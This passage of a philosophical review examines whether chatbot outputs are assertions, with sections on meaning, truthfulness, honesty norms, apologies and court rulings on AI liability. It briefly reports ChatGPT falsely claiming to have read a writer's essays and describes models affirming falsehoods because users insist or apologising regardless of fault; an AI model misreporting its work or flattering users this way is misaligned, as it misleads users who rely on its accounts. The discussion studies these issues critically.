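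### Whether the outputs mean anything

A more radical way to deny that chatbots assert is to deny that their sentences mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that intentions fix what words mean on a particular occasion, and that language models lack the right intentions. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she mistakes a piece of sports equipment for a flying mammal. Everyone else can see what it is, but most people would still judge that she has said something false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that when a chatbot produces the same sentence, nothing settles which kind of bat it is about, and readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. This is close to Mallory's view.

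Stone and Stojnić reply that words can mean something the speaker did not intend. A doctor points at Room 9 and says "She should receive her medication in two hours", not knowing that the patients have swapped rooms and that his watch has stopped. The nurse treats the wrong patient at the wrong time, but can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. They argue that words get their meaning from conventions, their history of use, and how a system selects them and fits them into a conversation. On their view, a chatbot can therefore produce meaningful sentences without a mind.

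The doctor example shows that meaning can differ from what a speaker intends, but not that it can exist without any intentions, because the doctor did mean to say something. Stone and Stojnić have a better case on how the models work. They explain that later processing gives a word different representations in different contexts, so "racket" near "tennis" is represented differently from "racket" meaning a noise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about is true only of the model's input.

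Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that writes the same sentences as English speakers but means something different by them. A model trained on its texts would plausibly be identical to one trained on ours. But if words get their meanings from the community they come from, the two models could produce sentences with different meanings despite being identical inside.

If chatbot outputs were meaningless, they could not describe anything, and even models fine-tuned for accuracy would fail Butlin and Viebahn's first requirement. But meaningful outputs need not be assertions. Stone and Stojnić want to be able to say that chatbots produce falsehoods, while explicitly avoiding the assumption that chatbots perform speech acts. For example, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays, although it had not retrieved them. That sentence can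 be false whether or not ChatGPT asserted it.

### Full assertion

Of the rival accounts, Cappelen and Dever's attributes the most to chatbots. They find existing theories of assertion too centred on humans. In a 2025 book that Stone and Stojnić quote, they defend the "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions and has beliefs and desires. Their main reason is that people understand chatbots by attributing such states to them, and that these attributions are too reliable for philosophers to dismiss lightly.

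Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be, given what we know about how it works. Attributing a mental state to a system can also help us predict its behaviour without being literally true, as when someone says that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. Grice's conditions are also more vulnerable to the charge of human-centredness than a requirement that speakers be subject to sanction, which concerns the speaker's place in a social practice and would apply to any being with interests.

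Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller use the example of an airport loudspeaker. If an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, they ask, why isn't the same announcement an assertion when a computer makes it? They say the computer's announcement has the same function and seems the same to listeners, who learn from it for the same reason. They call what the computer does "quasi-testimony", though Williams and Bayne take them to mean a kind of genuine testimony.

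Green and Michel reply that the argument assumes that function is what matters, which anyone who thinks assertion requires intentions will reject. Almotahari denies that listeners learn from the computer in the same way as from the employee, since only the employee can be cooperative. The proxy account suggests a simpler answer. Whether the employee or the computer announces a gate change, it is natural to say that the airline is telling passengers where to go. Both announcements could then be assertions without the computer asserting anything. This explanation works because an airport announcement has an obvious principal, so we can learn little from the example about a chatbot that answers questions on every subject for nobody in particular.

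The table shows who, if anyone, makes an assertion on each account when a chatbot states a fact.

| Account | Who asserts? |
|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | Nobody, unless a person is using the system as a proxy |
| Nickel; Arora | The person or company behind the machine, if there is one |
| Green and Michel | The principal, through a suitably sophisticated machine |
| Mallory | Nobody; a fictional character asserts within the make-believe |
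| Williams and Bayne | Nobody fully; the chatbot proto-asserts |
| Almotahari | Nobody, in the technical sense of "assertion" |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nobody; the output has no meaning of its own |
| Stone and Stojnić | Left open, though the output is meaningful |
| Freiman and Miller | The machine, by quasi-testimony |
| Cappelen and Dever | The chatbot |

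## What follows for truthfulness, honesty and accountability

Butlin and Viebahn do not argue that chatbots cannot lie, that no standard of truth applies to them, or that nobody is accountable for what they tell people, though these conclusions may seem to follow if chatbots don't make assertions. Other writers have worked out most of what might follow for users, developers and courts.

A truthful source says true things, an honest one says what it believes, and an accountable one answers for what it has said, for example by giving reasons or compensating for a loss. A teacher who mistakenly believes that Abéché is the capital of Chad and tells her class so is honest but not truthful. She is accountable if a pupil can challenge her with an atlas and expect her to respond to the objection.

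### Truthful outputs without a speaker

Truthfulness depends less than honesty or accountability on whether chatbots make assertions. To find out whether "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" is true, we need to know what the sentence means and what the capital is, but nothing about the chatbot. A standard of accuracy can therefore apply to outputs even if there is no speaker, just as a railway can be responsible for making sure its platform clocks show the right time.

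Owain Evans and colleagues proposed a standard of this kind in *Truthful AI* (2021). They preferred truthfulness to honesty partly because people can assess it without working out what a system believes. No system can be right about everything, so they suggested that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", roughly, false statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as likely false.

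Meeting such a standard would not make a chatbot an asserter. Löhr quotes van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, who hold that ChatGPT could not assert even if truth had been one of its design principles, because it still could not take responsibility for what it says.

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich 2026) proposes a stricter rule for domains where an answer can affect public debate or someone's health, liberty or legal status. In these domains, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that the public can inspect and challenge, such as cited records with a computation that outsiders can audit. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined" and give a reason. Jülich takes the idea from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought a mathematical statement was true only if someone could construct a proof of it.

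Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether she can still register for Thursday's election. If the system can produce the electoral office's current notice, it may answer yes or no. If the rules are unclear and no adequate record settles the matter, it must answer "Undetermined", even if the model is 95% confident. Jülich allows confidence estimates to contribute to a certificate but not to replace one. The answer may change when the public record changes, but not just because the model's confidence has risen.

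Jülich also argues that designers cannot avoid the third answer, "undetermined", by building a better yes-or-no system. A system that answered yes or no to every question in its scope, with a sound certificate each time, would be a method for settling all those questions. Where no such method exists, the system must leave some of them undetermined.

The system can follow this rule without performing speech acts, because "Asserted" is only a status that the interface gives a claim when its support is adequate. A certified answer can still be false if the records are wrong, and the system must withhold a true answer if it has no certificate. The proposal is therefore closer to a rule requiring speakers to have justification for what they assert than to one requiring truth. It also needs people to run it, because a challenge achieves nothing unless someone receives it and can withdraw the answer.

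### What users expect

Users may want more than good grounds. Markus Kneer, whose earlier studies of human speakers supported the justification rule, leads a project on norms for conversations with AI. The University of Graz describes a preliminary study in which more than 3,000 participants imagined asking at an airport counter for the gate of a flight to Paris and hearing "Gate 42". The researchers varied the basis for the answer.

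| What lies behind "Gate 42" | Did people count it as successful communication from a human? |
|---|---|
| The person guesses, and is wrong | Mostly no |
| The flight normally leaves from gate 42, but the answer may be wrong | Yes, even if it was wrong |
| The person guesses, and happens to be right | Mostly no |
| The person knows, and is right | Yes |

When the exchange was with a chatbot, people considered it successful only if the information was entirely correct, and a good reason for a wrong answer no longer helped. The university gives no percentages, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

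Kneer concludes that people place very high demands on machines. They may be holding chatbots to a stricter norm of assertion, or they may be judging them as instruments. A departures board that shows the wrong gate has failed, even if the flight usually leaves from that gate. Answers to the question about successful communication don't show which explanation is right, because the question isn't about whether anyone made a claim.

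People can demand a lot of an AI system and still trust it. In the preprint *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, Kneer, Loi and Christen compare people's trust in an AI system with their trust in a human expert of equal ability. According to *NIHAI*, a summary of the project from HERA, a European network of humanities funders, the match between people's trust and the system's ability varies significantly by domain. A finding about airport gates may therefore not carry over to medical or legal advice.

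### What honesty rules can mean

Strictly speaking, honesty requires a speaker who has beliefs and presents a sentence as something they believe. On most accounts, lying involves asserting something insincerely, so if chatbots cannot assert, they cannot lie. But deception doesn't require assertion. In an example of Kant's, a man misleads onlookers without asserting anything by packing his luggage so that they will conclude he is going on a journey.

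Developers nevertheless give their models rules about honesty. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, and persuasive writing and role-play set up by the user do not count as lying. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI also instructs them not to lie to users.

Read literally, these rules assume a model can make sincere assertions. But they can still guide training if it cannot, because developers can sort outputs by how a reasonable user would take them. The false sentence "Abéché is the capital of Chad" breaks the rules as an answer to a geography question, but not as a confused character's line in a story the user requested.

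It is harder to say what counts as belief in a chatbot. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in Llama models that tracked whether statements were true, and such patterns offer a partial substitute for belief. Suppose one of them marks the sentence about Abéché as false, but the model produces it anyway because the user insists on it. This fault differs from having learned the wrong city. Developers could address the first fault by no longer rewarding agreement in training, and the second by supplying better information. It is useful to call only the first dishonesty, even if the model has no beliefs in the full sense.

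Some philosophers call chatbot output "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to truth. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz 2025) cites several of them. The description fits a model tuned only to please raters, but it is less apt for a model tuned for accuracy. Such a model may not care about truth, but truth helped determine which outputs its training favoured.

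### Who answers to the user?

Accountability is harder to separate from assertion. If a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, he has an obligation to you in particular to be right and to have a good reason for saying it. Löhr argues that conversations with chatbots seem to create similar obligations, but that nobody is in a position to bear them. He calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

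His example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary assistant that controls a household's devices, chats with its owner and gradually learns the owner's habits, which may take a year according to the manual. Alexa tells its owner, who is in Amsterdam, that a film starts at 8pm, but that is the time in Hong Kong. On another day the owner tells it to turn the oven on at six, and comes home to cold food.

Löhr accepts that Amazon would be responsible for some of what Alexa does. If someone orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon should apologize. It would also be responsible if Alexa made racist remarks or kept making the same mistakes after it should have learned better. But he thinks complaining to Amazon about the oven would be futile. The device is not defective, because it is still learning as advertised, and Amazon can neither control nor explain what the device did that evening.

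Löhr must therefore either broaden our notion of responsibility so that it applies to the chatbot itself, or say that chatbots don't really speak, in which case he thinks we have no language for what they do. He prefers the first option.

Löhr lets Amazon off too easily. A company that sells a device knowing it will make mistakes for a year has decided that its customers will live with those mistakes, and it could compensate them. As HERA describes it, *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies can be responsible for harm involving chatbots because they keep meaningful control and oversight after release. This is a good account of responsibility for harm, but it does not fully answer Löhr's point about speech. Amazon may owe the customer compensation for a ruined dinner, yet it would be odd to say that Amazon told her the wrong time for the film.

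The alternative that Löhr rejects also has fewer drawbacks than he suggests. We already say that a thermometer reads 20 degrees or that a departures board shows gate 42, though neither device speaks. We can say in the same sense that Alexa gave the wrong time, without supposing that it is accountable to anyone for the error.

Löhr lists Butlin and Viebahn among the philosophers who use proxies to fill the gap, and says that these philosophers all think a proxy is necessary to make sense of AI speech. Butlin and Viebahn's own words don't support this. In the passage he quotes, they say only that LaMDA and Sparrow are poor candidates for asserting, because losing credibility is not bad for these systems. In their abstract, they say that people *can* use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, which does not imply that someone is speaking through a chatbot whenever it answers a question. When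 nobody is, their view implies that there is no assertion for anyone to be accountable for, though a company may still be responsible for a harm.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think the lack of a responsible speaker also affects what users may believe. In their view, a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong as a claim about all beliefs, since a person can learn the temperature from an old thermometer whose maker died long ago. It is more plausible as a claim about the reasons people owe one another. A doctor who tells a patient "the chatbot recommended it" has not adequately defended the treatment unless the doctor, or someone else, is willing to take responsibility for the recommendation.

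### Why a chatbot's apology repairs so little

People often answer for misleading someone by apologising, and chatbots readily produce apologies. In October 2024, a user complained to Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had cost them $130. Magnus and colleagues quote its reply that it was "really sorry", understood how frustrating this was, and wanted to "help make things right".

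Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with the weightiest kind of apology, which the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Smith lists twelve typical features, including that the person apologising accepts responsibility, regrets the wrong, feels appropriate emotions such as guilt, and commits to not repeating it. A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold has almost none of these features. They think Copilot's reply does no better, although it is longer.

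Part of their case rests on the claim that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, which Williams and Bayne would dispute. A stronger part concerns what apologies do. An apology can repair a relationship because the person admits a wrong and makes a credible commitment to change. But chatbots are prone to apologise when a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified, so their apologies do not amount to admissions. Better performance later does not show that the chatbot decided to change when it apologised.

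Treating the apology as make-believe does not help much. On Mallory's view, users can learn about the real world by pretending that a chatbot has told them something. But if they pretend that it is sorry, they learn only about an imaginary character. Magnus and colleagues allow that this could change if chatbots apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when they had made none. Users could then learn something about the mistake from the apology.

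For now, a chatbot's apology may still influence people. Magnus and colleagues cite research that treats apologies as a way for chatbots to keep consumers' trust after a failure. A company could therefore regain credibility through an apology even though nobody has committed to doing better. A user who has lost $130 would be better off with a correction, and perhaps a refund, from someone who can provide them.

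### How courts assign liability

Courts can decide who must pay for a false statement, or stop making it, without deciding whether a chatbot asserts. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard 2025) reports that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects, not as bearers of rights and duties. When an object causes harm, courts normally look for a responsible person, such as the owner of a dog or the manufacturer of a faulty product.

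On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results (LG München I 2026). Two related publishing companies had complained about the overviews shown for searches that combined the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. One overview began by answering "Yes" and said that the business was known for dubious practices. The overviews also linked the publishers to unrelated companies.

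Google argued that these were not its "assertions" (*Behauptungen*), because it was only displaying information from other websites. The court held that they were Google's own statements. The overviews evaluated the search results in new words, arranged them under new headings and added advice. Above all, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also relied on the fact that Google had chosen to offer the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

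The court could reach this result without asking what the AI believed or intended. It interpreted the words as a reasonable and unbiased audience would understand them, and it classed a statement as factual if evidence could show whether it was correct. The lack of a mind behind the words mattered only to Google's freedom to express opinions, which the court gave less weight because these opinions came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

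Google wanted to be liable only if it failed to act after learning of an obvious violation. The court was also worried that this rule would leave people harmed by a less obvious falsehood without an adequate remedy against Google. They could not have sued the people who wrote the linked pages either, because those writers had never made the statement.

The ruling is a preliminary order to stop making the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Such an order does not require proof of fault, so it does not settle whether Google would owe damages. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that the company would appeal.

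The Munich order protects the companies that the statements were about, whereas Löhr is concerned with what the recipient of a statement is owed. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is closer to his problem. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who had to travel after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after the journey. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay compensation for negligent misrepresentation. The case was easier than Löhr's because the chatbot was describing the airline's fares on the airline's website, so it was clear who ought to answer for the mistake.

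Companies do not always try to distance themselves from what their chatbots produce. Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, contrasts Google's defence with that of Character Technologies, which argued in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide that its chatbot's outputs were protected as free speech. The court did not accept the argument. Boyd suspects that technology companies treat chatbots as responsible speakers or as mere conduits depending on which suits them, though the two companies faced different kinds of claim.

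Boyd also doubts that a general warning removes responsibility. If a friend gives you confident but wrong directions to a restaurant, he can't excuse himself by saying he had warned you he was only human. The Munich court took a similar view of Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. It held that being able to check a statement does not normally remove liability for it, and noted that the overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable.

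Warnings mattered more in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, finding among other things that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen warnings about inaccurate output, would not have taken the statement as fact, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The ruling depended on how the reader would understand the words and on what the company had done, so the court did not have to decide whether ChatGPT had asserted anything.
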